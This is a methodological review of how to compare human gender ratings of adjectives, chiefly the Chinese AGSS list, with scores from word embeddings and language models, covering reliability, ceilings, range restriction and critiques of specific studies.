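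Zhu and Liu do not say whether they treated adjectives or respondents as the items when they calculated alpha, but their other results make it clear that they used adjectives. Their test comparing men and women implies that respondents' averages over the whole list had a standard deviation of about 0.125. Their standard deviations for answers and for word averages imply that answers to a single adjective typically had a standard deviation of about 0.62. With the 466 adjectives as items, the item variances add up to about 179 and the variance of respondents' totals is about 3,393, which gives an alpha of 0.949.

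This alpha is so high because there are so many adjectives. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated alpha for hypothetical tests of different lengths to show how much it depends on the number of items. With 466 items, an average correlation of only 0.04 between the answers to any two adjectives is enough to produce an alpha of 0.949.

### Intraclass correlation and single raters

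The intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure the stability of the averages directly. It treats each answer as the word's true value plus an error that belongs to the rater. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use this version for an average of $k$ raters:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,k)=\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}$$

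Here $\sigma_\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the errors. More raters make the error term smaller. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that the value for $k=1$ is the expected correlation between two single raters, and the value for larger $k$ is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters.

For AGSS, the published standard deviations imply a variance of about 0.37 between words and 0.38 between raters judging the same word. The ICC is then 0.49 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all 108, so the AGSS averages seem to be more stable than the reported alpha suggests. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses a similar method for word lists that publish only averages and standard deviations. A typical AGSS average has a standard error of about 0.06, so the 95% interval around the average of 1.59 for "decorous" is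 roughly 1.47 to 1.71.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to say which one they used. The forms differ, for example, in whether they count a rater's general tendency to rate towards "men" as error. In AGSS that tendency is so small that this choice hardly matters. It matters much more whether the ICC is for a single rater or for the average of many. If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.49" without saying which, the list's average ratings could be very reliable (if 0.49 is for a single rater) or poor (if it is for the average).

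Leave-one-rater-out agreement compares individual raters with the group. For rater $j$, it is the correlation between that person's answers and the average answers of everyone else:

$$r_j^{\mathrm{LOO}}=\mathrm{corr}\left(y_{ij},\ \bar{y}_{i,(-j)}\right)$$

The average correlation between each rater's scores and the consensus shows how well a typical person agrees with the rest. It is usually much lower than the reliability of the averaged scores. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of 140 speech samples. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.979, but a single rater's scores correlated with the consensus at only 0.62. The expected correlation is roughly the square root of the product of the single-rater reliability and the reliability of the averaged scores, which gives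 0.60 for the speech raters and about 0.70 for AGSS.

A model whose scores correlate at 0.75 with the AGSS ratings would thus do better than a typical respondent but still be far from perfect. Doing better than one person is an easy standard because each person's answers include personal quirks that cancel out in an average. A model trained on many people's writing may also have averaged out some of those quirks.

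Leave-one-out agreement can also help find careless raters, whose answers will not correlate with anyone else's. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend this use in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. They also suggest checking whether a participant's answers correlate more with a popular chat model's than with the other participants', since some people now use a chat model to fill in the questionnaire. Including such answers in the human baseline would make the model's scores look closer to human ratings than they are.

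### How many raters are enough

Conde and colleagues advise starting with 12 raters, calculating alpha with the raters as items, and recruiting more if it is below 0.8. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many. If the current reliability is $R$ and the target is $R^*$, the number of raters has to grow by a factor of

$$m=\frac{R^*(1-R)}{R\,(1-R^*)}$$

In their example, 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, and they conclude that the researcher needs 1.6 times as many, or about 20. This is an arithmetic error, because the formula gives 0.32/0.12, or 2.67 times as many, which is 32 raters. With 20 raters, the reliability would be only about 0.71.

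The number of raters needed depends on how much people disagree. With the AGSS single-rater reliability of 0.49, five raters would reach 0.8 and ten would reach 0.9. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe places in images looked, the single-rating reliability was 0.138, so reaching 0.8 would take 25 ratings per image.

### The reliability ceiling

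Random errors weaken a correlation because they add variation to one column that has no counterpart in the other. Suppose the observed gender ratings are $x=t+e$ and the observed model scores are $y=s+f$, where $t$ and $s$ are the stable parts and $e$ and $f$ are random errors unrelated to anything else. The errors do not affect the covariance (the average product of the two columns' differences from their averages), so the covariance of $x$ and $y$ equals that of $t$ and $s$. They do increase the standard deviations in the denominator of Pearson's formula:

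$$r_{xy}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(t,s)}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(t,s)}{\sigma_t\sigma_s}\cdot\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_y}$$

Reliability is the stable share of the variance, $\sigma_t^2/\sigma_x^2$ for the ratings and $\sigma_s^2/\sigma_y^2$ for the model scores. This gives the attenuation formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings}\times\text{reliability of model score}}$$

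For example, a true correlation of 0.7 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 would appear as 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.9), or 0.59. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the reliability ceiling, the highest correlation a model could reach. If the model score has no random error, the ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability. It is 0.89 for ratings with a reliability of 0.8, and above 0.99 for AGSS. If a model correlates with AGSS at only 0.6, having too few raters doesn't explain the gap.

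The same formula can correct an observed correlation for noise. In the study of perceived safety, a model's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.262. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.525, which limits any model's correlation with them to a little over 0.7. Dividing 0.262 by that maximum gives a corrected correlation of about 0.36, so the model would have matched people poorly even without noise in the ratings.

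Papers define the ceiling differently, so it is risky to compare "percent of ceiling" between them. *The Grounding Gap* uses the correlation between two separate panels of raters and describes it as the most that a noiseless model could expect to reach. This limit is too low because it reflects the errors of both panels, while a noiseless model's score would be reduced only by the errors of the panel it is compared with. If two panels correlate at 0.8, the noiseless model could reach 0.89. *Semantic projection* adjusts its median correlation from 0.47 to 0.61, which is roughly 0.47 divided by the median agreement between raters, 0.76. The attenuation formula instead divides by the square root of the reliability of the average ratings. If 0.76 is that reliability, the corrected figure is 0.54. If 0.76 is the agreement between single raters, the average ratings are more reliable than that and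 the corrected figure is even lower.

The reliability of model scores also limits how closely they can correlate with human ratings. Du and colleagues trained 32 sets of word vectors on each text, changing only the random numbers used to start the training. For most pairs of gender words, such as "he" and "she", the ICC between trainings was above 0.6, and values from 0.5 to 0.75 are usually considered moderate. With a reliability of 0.6, even an otherwise perfect model could reach a correlation of only √(0.99 × 0.6), or 0.77, with the AGSS ratings. Averaging the scores from five trainings would raise their reliability to 0.88 and the maximum correlation to 0.93. Rare words had unstable scores more often than common ones.

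The ceiling accounts only for random error. If nearly all raters judge "effeminate" by its meaning, a new sample of raters will do the same, so the rating will be very reliable. A score based on how the word is used will still differ from that rating, and adding raters will not reduce the difference.

### The words on the list

A correlation also depends on how widely the words are spread out. If a list contains only words near the middle of the scale, small errors are enough to scramble their order. This is called range restriction. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the ratings in the narrower list divided by the standard deviation in the full list. If the relation between ratings and scores is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, a correlation of $r$ in the full list becomes

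$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r=0.5$ and half the spread, the correlation falls to 0.25/√0.8125, or 0.28, even though the model's errors are the same size as before.

The effect can create a false difference between groups of words. In AGSS, the ratings of positive adjectives have a standard deviation of 0.72 and those of negative adjectives 0.46. If a model had a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings of positive adjectives and was equally accurate for negative ones, its correlation for the negative ones would be 0.43, because their ratings vary less. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model is less accurate for negative adjectives.

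Choosing only words with strong gender associations raises the correlation between human and model scores. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* compared scores from its collection of books with two sets of human judgements. The rank correlation was 0.59 for the 63 adjectives that Williams and Bennett had labelled as male or female stereotypes, but only 0.33 for 300 adjectives with graded ratings. The 63 adjectives were those on which at least three quarters of the judges of each sex had agreed, which excluded the doubtful cases.

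Range restriction in reverse could account for most of that gap. If the 300 ratings followed a normal distribution and the 63 words came from its two ends, the standard deviation of their ratings would be about 1.8 times that of the full list, and the formula would raise 0.33 to 0.53. The estimate is rough because the two sets of judgements differ in other ways and the formula is for Pearson's correlation, but it suggests that 0.59 is not evidence of a much better match. Joseph and Morgan also found that word vectors matched surveys best on questions where the survey averages were most spread out.

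Even with a fair mix of words, another set of adjectives would give a somewhat different correlation. A confidence interval shows how much. Fisher's method converts the correlation to

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ words. For 0.59 and 63 adjectives, $z$ is 0.678 and the standard error is 0.129, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.425 to 0.931. Converting back gives correlations from 0.40 to 0.73. The method is only approximate for rank correlations. The table shows how the interval narrows with more words.

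| Words | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | −0.54 to 0.97 |
| 63 | 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| 466 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

These intervals assume that the words are independent, but real lists often contain many near-synonyms. About ten of the 34 AGSS adjectives rated above 4 mean strongly built. A model that gets one of them right will probably get them all right, so they provide less evidence than ten independent words would, and the true interval is wider. A researcher can allow for this by grouping the synonyms and resampling whole groups.

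A paper's margin of error may cover only the variation between runs of a model, which is usually much smaller than the variation between sets of words. For example, the ± values in a ranking of models in *The Grounding Gap* come from resampling ten runs of each model on the same words.

### Sides, slopes and errors

A correlation can be close to 1 even when the model's scores are badly wrong. The table compares the AGSS ratings of five adjectives with the answers of three invented chat models on the same scale from 1 (female) to 5 (male).

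| Adjective | Gender rating | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 4.44 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| vulgar | 3.62 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| selfless | 3.00 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| cute | 2.26 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| decorous | 1.59 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| **Pearson's correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| **Correct side of neutral** | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Slope** | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
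| **Root mean squared error** | | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Model A has the highest correlation, but it rates every word as female, including "powerful". Model B puts the words in the right order and on the right side of the midpoint, but too close to it, so "decorous" looks almost neutral. Model C has the lowest correlation because it swaps "powerful" and "vulgar", but its scores are by far the closest to the human ratings.

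Sign agreement is the share of words that people and the model put on the same side of neutral. ("Selfless" is not counted because its rating is exactly 3, which is neutral.) This share should be compared with the result of simple guessing. The book-based scores agreed with the human side for 64% of the 300 adjectives, but in AGSS, a model that called every adjective male would be right for 304 of the 457 adjectives that are not exactly neutral, or 67%. Calculating the share separately for male and female words and averaging the two removes this advantage, because such a model would get 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. Words very close to neutral are best left out, since an adjective rated 3.05 could easily fall on the other side with new raters.

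The slope is how much the model score changes when the human rating rises by one point. It equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the model scores, divided by the standard deviation of the human ratings. Model B's slope of 0.20 means that a one-point difference between two adjectives' human ratings corresponds to a difference of 0.2 points in the model's scores. Conde and colleagues warn that chat models may use too narrow a range, with answers between 2 and 4, when the prompt contains no examples of extreme words. Noise in the human ratings also lowers the slope, but by only about 1% for ratings as reliable as those in AGSS.

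The root mean squared error (RMSE) is a typical distance between the two columns:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i)^2}$$

RMSE squares each error, so large errors count for more. It also needs a baseline for comparison, such as a model that answers 3 (neutral) for every adjective. On the five adjectives, that model would have an RMSE of 1.00, hardly worse than Model A. On the whole of AGSS, where most words are closer to neutral, its RMSE would be only about 0.62. An RMSE of 0.6 on that list would therefore be a poor result, though it sounds small on a five-point scale.

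A model can have a lower RMSE than another and still correlate less with human ratings. Wan and colleagues had people and models rate how likely someone is to say that a woman has a given physical attribute, on a scale from 1 to 7. The version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions had a lower RMSE than the original (1.75 against 2.72) but also a lower correlation (0.49 against 0.58). Its ratings were closer to the human ones overall, but they were a poorer guide to which attributes people associate more with women.

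The slope and RMSE make sense only if the human and model scores use the same units, so they suit chat models that answer the human questionnaire. Differences of cosines or of log probabilities have no natural conversion to a five-point scale. Sign agreement needs only a shared neutral point, but that is doubtful for some scores, such as the BERT scores in which about 80% of trait adjectives fall on the male side.

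The share of word pairs that the model and human raters put in the same order doesn't depend on the units of the scores, but it also needs a baseline. *Semantic projection* divides the model's 65% by the 73% that human raters achieved and concludes that the model reached 90% of the upper bound. But random scores would get 50% of the pairs right, which is 68% of that bound. The model covered 15 of the 23 percentage points between chance and human agreement, or about 65% of that gap.

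### Pleasantness as a shared cause

Because people tend to rate pleasant words as more feminine, a score that measures only pleasantness will still correlate with gender ratings. In the Glasgow norms, pleasantness and femininity ratings correlate at 0.42. If such a score correlated at 0.80 with the pleasantness ratings, it would correlate at about 0.34 (0.42 × 0.80) with the femininity ratings.

Partial correlation checks for this. It is the correlation between two columns after removing what a straight-line relation with a third column can predict. With $x$ for the gender ratings, $y$ for the model scores and $z$ for pleasantness,

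$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

For the score that measures only pleasantness, the numerator is 0.336 − 0.336, so the partial correlation is 0. If the observed correlation were 0.60, the partial correlation would be 0.264/0.545, or 0.48, so most of the agreement would remain after accounting for pleasantness.

How much pleasantness can raise the correlation between human and model scores depends on the list. In AGSS, whether an adjective is positive or negative has a correlation of only about 0.12 with its gender rating, so a model score that only separated compliments from insults would reach about 0.12 at most. Pleasantness therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.5 with AGSS, but it could explain a good part of a correlation that size with the Glasgow norms. The same check works for word frequency.

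Noise in the third column makes the correction too weak. If the pleasantness ratings in the example had a reliability of only 0.7, their correlations with the gender ratings and the model scores would fall to 0.35 and 0.67. The partial correlation would then be 0.14, even though the model scores still contain no information about gender.

The correction can also be too strong. If people associate women with good qualities, as research on the women-are-wonderful effect suggests, then "warm" may seem feminine partly because it is pleasant. Controlling for pleasantness would then remove part of the stereotype. Reporting both the ordinary and the partial correlation lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction.

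## Chinese adjectives rated by people and by word embeddings

Jiao and Luo compared the AGSS ratings with gender scores from word embeddings that they had trained on Chinese news, and found a correlation of about 0.5. The model scores follow the ratings fairly closely for adjectives that people rate as female, but hardly at all for those that people rate as male.

### Training the two sets of vectors

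Jiao and Luo used text from SogouCA, which Sogou Labs collected from dozens of Chinese news websites, according to *Knowledge-guided Unsupervised Rhetorical Parsing for Text Summarization* (2019). Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so they first used a program to divide the text into words. They then trained two embeddings with the same settings.

The first, CBOW, learns by predicting each word from the words around it. The second, CWE, does the same but also learns a vector for every Chinese character. It represents each context word by a vector halfway between the word's own vector and the average of its characters' vectors. Jiao and Luo's example is *xianjing* ("demure"), whose first character means "refined" and usually describes women, and whose second means "quiet". CWE can learn about this word from other words that contain either character, as well as from the word's own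 appearances, which are all CBOW can use.

Jiao and Luo checked the vectors with 17,813 analogy questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" On questions about meaning, CBOW got 23.5% right and CWE 24.6%, compared with 30.2% for vectors that other researchers had trained on about twice as much text. Noisy vectors probably lower every correlation with human ratings, but there is no obvious reason why they would lower it only for male adjectives.

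### Agreement on one side only

Each adjective's model score is the projection of its embedding onto the difference between the embeddings of the Chinese words for "he" and "she". A positive score means a male lean. The table gives the Pearson correlations between these scores and the AGSS ratings. The last column gives a rough estimate of the correlation that range restriction alone would produce if the same linear relationship held across the whole list.

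| Adjectives | Number | CBOW | CWE | Expected from one straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 466 | 0.489 | 0.503 | 0.50 |
| Female-rated (below 3) | 153 | 0.673 | 0.628 | about 0.37 |
| Male-rated (above 3) | 304 | 0.036 | 0.020 | about 0.33 |

Splitting the list at neutral narrows the spread of ratings in each part, so both correlations should fall. Judging from the counts and averages that Zhu and Liu report, the spread is about 0.6 times that of the full list for the male-rated adjectives and about 0.7 times for the female-rated ones. The correlation for the male-rated adjectives should then be about 0.33, but the observed correlation was only 0.036 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.15). For the female-rated adjectives, the correlation rose. Noise in the ratings can't explain the difference either, because with 108 raters the averages would have a reliability of about 0.97 even within the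 male-rated group.

A bent line fits these results better. In this pattern, the model score falls steadily as the human rating becomes more female, but stays level across the male-rated adjectives, apart from noise. If the noise is equally large everywhere and gives the correlation of 0.673 among female-rated adjectives, the correlation for the whole list is roughly 0.5, as Jiao and Luo found. That overall correlation therefore probably comes from good agreement on a third of the adjectives and almost none on the rest, rather than moderate agreement throughout.

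Jiao and Luo also compare the two embeddings. They suggest that character vectors help capture gender, because CWE has the higher overall correlation. They also suggest that character vectors may do harm, because CBOW does better on female-rated adjectives. The overall gap of 0.014 is too small to support the first suggestion. Both embeddings were trained on the same text and scored the same adjectives, but the gap would be significant only if their scores correlated with each other at about 0.98 or higher. The gap on female-rated adjectives would require a correlation of about 0.93 or higher. Jiao and Luo do not report the correlation between the two sets of scores.

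### How many male-rated adjectives lean male

Jiao and Luo's paper is inconsistent about how many adjectives have male-leaning model scores. They write that only a third of the 304 male-rated adjectives, or about 101, lean male and that the others lean female. Even if all 153 female-rated adjectives and all nine neutral ones also leaned male, the total would be about 263, but the paper's table lists 283 male-leaning adjectives for CBOW and 316 for CWE.

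The counts are more believable than the sentence. Jiao and Luo say that most female-rated adjectives lean female in the embeddings, so at most 76 of these 153 adjectives can lean male. Even if all nine neutral adjectives also lean male, at least 198 (65%) of the male-rated adjectives must lean male in CBOW and at least 231 (76%) in CWE. The proportions in the sentence may be reversed, at least for CBOW.

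The table's male and female columns may also be swapped. This would fit the average model scores, which are slightly negative for both embeddings (−0.020 and −0.029). But CBOW would then have only 183 male-leaning adjectives. If 101 of those were male-rated, the other 82 would be among the 162 female-rated and neutral adjectives. Half of those 162 would then lean male, compared with a third of the male-rated adjectives, which is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation of 0.489.

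Jiao and Luo suggest a simpler explanation for the negative averages, which is that the negative scores are fewer than the positive ones but farther from zero. The bent line would have the same effect, since strongly female adjectives would get strongly negative scores while strongly male ones would score close to the rest. The published totals don't completely rule out an error in the table. That would require a recount from the individual scores.

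The conflict undermines the claim that the embeddings put most male-rated adjectives on the female side, but it doesn't affect the near-zero correlation, which doesn't depend on which score counts as neutral.

### The "hypocrisy" explanation

Jiao and Luo noticed that the human ratings cluster between 2.5 and 3.5, while the model scores are more spread out. They accept that the different scales may explain this, but also suggest "hypocrisy", meaning that people play down an adjective's gender lean when asked about it.

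The difference in spread is not evidence of this, because a projection score has no fixed unit. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple every score without changing how the words relate to each other. The spread of these scores therefore can't be compared with the spread of ratings on a five-point scale.

Averaging also narrows the spread of the ratings, because raters who lean opposite ways on an adjective cancel out. In AGSS, the standard deviation is 0.87 for individual answers but only about 0.61 for the adjectives' averages, so averaging removes roughly half the variance even if raters answer frankly. Honest answers may also fall near the middle of the scale, since few adjectives describe almost only one sex.

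Some raters may still have given more neutral ratings than they believed, but a uniform shift towards neutral would not change the correlations. This could explain the difference in correlations between male and female adjectives only if raters disguised their views of the male adjectives in particular, and did so unevenly enough to change the ranking of those adjectives substantially.

### The "outdated knowledge" explanation

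Jiao and Luo explain the male-rated adjectives differently. They argue that some adjectives once used for men have become neutral in written Chinese and that online news reflects such changes quickly. They think the public has not noticed, so the raters answered from outdated knowledge.

The dates make this unlikely. Zhang (2018) records in *Sogou news* that researchers were already using SogouCA in 2015. Zhu and Liu published AGSS in October 2020 without saying when they ran the survey. Unless they ran it at least five years before publication, the raters answered after journalists had written the news. People can keep old associations for longer than that, but there is no reason to think the corpus contains newer usage than the raters had met.

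If outdated knowledge were the problem, it should affect older raters more. In AGSS, the averages of the two age groups hardly differ, though younger raters stayed somewhat closer to neutral, which may reflect some change between generations. But such a change would lower the correlation only if it were large for some male adjectives and small for others, and left the female adjectives in roughly the same order.

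Researchers could test this by correlating the model scores separately with the younger and older raters' averages. If Jiao and Luo are right, the correlation for male-rated adjectives should be clearly higher with the younger raters' averages.

### Seventy-three years of the *People's Daily*

Jiao and Luo's evidence that male adjectives have become neutral is Zhu and Liu's study of the *People's Daily* from 1946 to 2018. Zhu and Liu counted how often each AGSS adjective appeared in each year and calculated a weighted average of the ratings. If $g_i$ is the gender rating of adjective $i$ and $n_{iy}$ is the number of times it appeared in year $y$, the newspaper's score for that year is

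$$G_y=\frac{\sum_i g_i\,n_{iy}}{\sum_i n_{iy}}$$

Only 256 of the 466 adjectives were used in the calculation, because the program found no uses of the other 210. This is surprising given the archive's size. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025) puts the newspaper at about 10 million words a year, or some 700 million from 1950 to 2019. All 466 adjectives received scores from SogouCA, which is about half that size. Part of the difference may be because Zhu and Liu's software had to label each word's part of speech and may not have labelled some of the 210 as adjectives.

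The yearly score moved towards neutral (3) over the whole period but never reached it. It was unusually high from 1963 to 1979 but dipped from 1972 to 1974, when "great" became much rarer and the more female "cordial" and "friendly" became more common. Zhu and Liu link the dip to articles criticising the far left, and a second, smaller peak in 1976 and 1977 to the radicals' renewed control of the newspaper.

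None of this can show that an adjective's gender association changed over time, because the formula uses the same rating for every year. The table illustrates this with three AGSS ratings and invented counts.

| Adjective | Gender rating | Uses in year A | Uses in year B |
|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 4.44 | 800 | 300 |
| selfless | 3.00 | 150 | 500 |
| cute | 2.26 | 50 | 200 |
| **Newspaper's score** | | **4.12** | **3.28** |

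The score falls by 0.84 only because the newspaper printed "powerful" less often. If journalists had kept using "powerful" 800 times a year but applied it equally to women and men, the score would not have changed. The method can detect a change in which adjectives a newspaper prints, but not a change in whom they describe, which is what Jiao and Luo need. It also counts every use of an adjective, so "great" raises the score whether it describes a man, a victory or a political movement.

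Zhu and Liu's second analysis is closer to actual usage because it looks at phrases where an AGSS adjective comes directly before a person's name. They checked by hand that each name belonged to a person and whether that person was a man or a woman. The most common adjective was "great" for men and "stubborn" for women, which gave the paper its title. The next most common were "cunning" and "honest" for men, and "kind" and "unfortunate" for women. Over time, the average rating of the adjectives before men's names moved from clearly male towards neutral and even female. Zhu and Liu did not calculate a yearly series for women.

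This trend suggests that writers now describe men with words such as "gentle" and "cute", which would make those adjectives less exclusively female. It doesn't show that "valiant" or "burly" has become less male, which would require evidence that writers increasingly apply such words to women. The second analysis therefore doesn't support Jiao and Luo's explanation either.

Zhu and Liu also report that the newspaper's yearly score correlated negatively with China's GDP (−0.30), GDP per person (−0.31) and growth in GDP per person (−0.27) from 1953 to 2017. They conclude that the economy does better in periods of greater gender equality, which is far more than the figures can support. GDP rose over most of these decades while the newspaper's language moved towards neutral, and any two series with long trends will tend to correlate. The correlation with growth is less affected by this problem,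 but it is weak, and the years of the Cultural Revolution were unusual in many other ways.

Researchers can train separate embeddings on different periods to find out whether an adjective's own associations changed. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* does this for the *People's Daily*, with vectors for every year and every decade from 1950 to 2019. It includes only words that appear more than ten times, so many AGSS adjectives would probably be missing from a single year's vectors, and the decade vectors would be more useful. If male adjectives had lost their male lean, their scores should move towards neutral from one decade to the next, provided "he" and "she" had kept their meanings.

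### Another possible reason for the split

The word for "he" may explain the bent line better than changes in the language do. In writing, it can also refer to a person of unknown gender, so male adjectives would share fewer distinctive contexts with "he" than female adjectives share with "she". Subtracting the "he" and "she" vectors would then separate the female adjective "demure" from the neutral "cautious" more easily than it would separate the male adjective "burly" from "cautious".

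*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* provides some indirect support for this. It compared the gender scores of 23,961 two-character Chinese words with human ratings of how concrete the words are, and words with more masculine scores tended to be more abstract. The most male adjectives in AGSS, however, are mostly concrete words for strong bodies. If the masculine end of the gender direction contains abstract words instead of words about men, those adjectives would not stand out there. The abstraction study used different vectors and at least five pairs of gender words, so its result may not apply to Jiao and Luo's scores. The result also suggests that adding more pairs might not solve the problem.

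Some male-rated adjectives also describe things other than men. AGSS includes *feizhuang* ("stout and strong"), for example, which writers also use for livestock. A static vector would mix such uses with descriptions of people. Reading some of the sentences that contain male-rated adjectives with unexpectedly low model scores would show how often this happens.

### Later Chinese work on gender bias

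Zhu and Liu hoped that AGSS would help reduce gender bias in Chinese language software. Their group soon moved from adjectives to sentences. In *Construction of Chinese Sentence-Level Gender-Unbiased Data Set and Evaluation of Gender Bias*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2021), including Zhu and Liu, used 16 pairs of gendered terms to select 20,000 sentences without gender bias from print media. They tested five pretrained language models on these sentences and found different degrees of bias. This method measures how a model treats gendered terms in a neutral sentence, so it doesn't need a human rating for each adjective. However, it can't show whether a model's associations are stronger or weaker than people's.

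*CORGI-PM* lists AGSS among earlier resources that focus mainly on words or grammar, and uses the kind of score that Jiao and Luo tested against AGSS. To find possibly biased sentences, the project scored words by their position between "she" and "he", using vectors from several Chinese models, and retrieved sentences containing the words with the strongest leanings. It then scored the retrieved sentences and passed the highest-scoring ones to human annotators, who judged 5,200 to be biased and 22,500 unbiased. The share of biased sentences may be low partly because many candidates came from the collection by Zhao and colleagues, who had selected them for being unbiased.

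Jiao and Luo's result suggests that this kind of search may miss sentences with male stereotypes more easily. If the scores follow human judgement only for female adjectives, the words with the most strongly male scores may not be the ones that people associate with men. The annotators could not recover biased sentences that the search missed, only reject unbiased ones that it found. The problem may be smaller in *CORGI-PM*, which used other models and did not limit the search to adjectives. Calculating the correlation between its word scores and AGSS separately for male-rated and female-rated adjectives would help check this.

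## Human ratings against word embeddings and masked language models

Comparisons in English cover adjectives, occupations and social groups. Nearly all date from before 2025 and used static embeddings or masked language models such as BERT, which are much smaller than today's chat models. They therefore show how well the older models' scores matched human ratings, but provide little evidence about current systems.

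### Adjectives in a century of books

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, wanted to trace stereotypes through the twentieth century, for most of which there are few surveys. They used nine sets of word vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on historical American English and Google Books. For each decade, they averaged the vectors of female words into one vector, $\vec{f}$, and those of male words into another, $\vec{m}$. An adjective's score is the difference between its distances to the two:

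$$\text{score}(w)=\lVert\vec{w}-\vec{m}\rVert-\lVert\vec{w}-\vec{f}\rVert$$

An adjective closer to the female average gets a positive score. (The article describes the subtraction in the opposite order, which would reverse the meaning of its results.) Using cosines instead of distances makes almost no difference. In the study's preprint, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017), the two kinds of gender score had correlations above 0.99.

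The human baseline was two sets of adjective scores that Williams and Best published in 1977 and 1990. Of the 300 adjectives, 70 were too rare in the historical text, leaving 230. Garg and colleagues compared the 1977 scores with the 1970s vectors and the 1990 scores with the 1990s vectors. They report $r^2$, the square of Pearson's correlation, which was at least 0.095 in both decades. The lower correlation was therefore about 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.42. They conclude that the vectors capture human stereotypes of adjectives, "although noisily".

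A correlation within each decade does not show that the vectors track change between decades, which is what a historian would want. If people's ratings barely changed between the two surveys, vectors from either decade could match both. A better test would take the adjectives whose ratings changed most and check whether their model scores moved in the same direction. The dates are also doubtful. Garg and colleagues describe the 1990 scores as a repeat of the 1977 survey, but the 1990 publication appears to be the book on the 25-country study, whose results first came out in 1982.

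The neutral points of the two scales did not match either. In both decades, an adjective at the midpoint of the human scale had a slightly male score in the vectors, as did occupations with equal numbers of women and men. Generic uses of "he" and differences in word frequency could both cause this shift, so the sign of a small score is weak evidence of an adjective's gender association.

The most extreme scores contain some obvious noise. In the preprint's lists, "honorable" is among the three most male adjectives in every decade, probably because it is also a title for judges and politicians. "Masculine" is among the ten most female adjectives of the 1980s. Garg and colleagues warn readers to look at these lists as a whole instead of relying on individual words.

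### Adjectives attached to male and female nouns

Word vectors don't record whom an adjective describes. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* avoids this problem by using about 37 million noun-adjective pairs from digitised books, where a grammar program had matched each adjective to the noun it describes. The nouns come in 23 male and female pairs, including "waiter" and "waitress", and "he" and "she".

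The model predicts which adjective a writer will attach to a noun. Each adjective $a$ has a background value $m_a$ for how common it is overall. The model then adds an effect for the noun's basic meaning, one for its gender and one for whether it is singular or plural:

$$p(a\mid n,s)\propto\exp\left(m_a+\eta_{a,s}^{\text{noun}}+\eta_{a,s}^{\text{gender}}+\eta_{a,s}^{\text{number}}\right)$$

"Queens" has the same noun effect as "king" and "queen", so the gender effect can capture how female nouns differ from male ones across all the pairs.

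Suppose "brave" and "lovely" were the only adjectives and equally common overall. Let "lovely" have a female effect of 1.1 and "brave" a male effect of 0.7, with all other effects at zero. After a female noun, the probability of "lovely" is $e^{1.1}/(e^{1.1}+1)$, or 0.75. After a male noun, it is $1/(1+e^{0.7})$, or 0.33.

The $s$ in the formula stands for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). It is a latent variable, so the model has to infer it because it isn't labelled in the text. Hoyle and colleagues used a sentiment dictionary to keep these inferences close to each word's usual tone. They also added a penalty that pushes small effects to zero. Without the sentiments, the penalty and the effects of noun and number, the model would rank adjectives in the same order as pointwise mutual information, the corrected co-occurrence count.

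The rank correlation with human judgements was 0.59 for Williams and Bennett's 63 clear stereotypes but only 0.33 for the 300 graded ratings. Those ratings were averages of the two sets that Garg and colleagues had used. Knowing exactly whom each adjective described therefore did not match the graded ratings clearly better than the decade vectors did, since their correlation was about 0.31.

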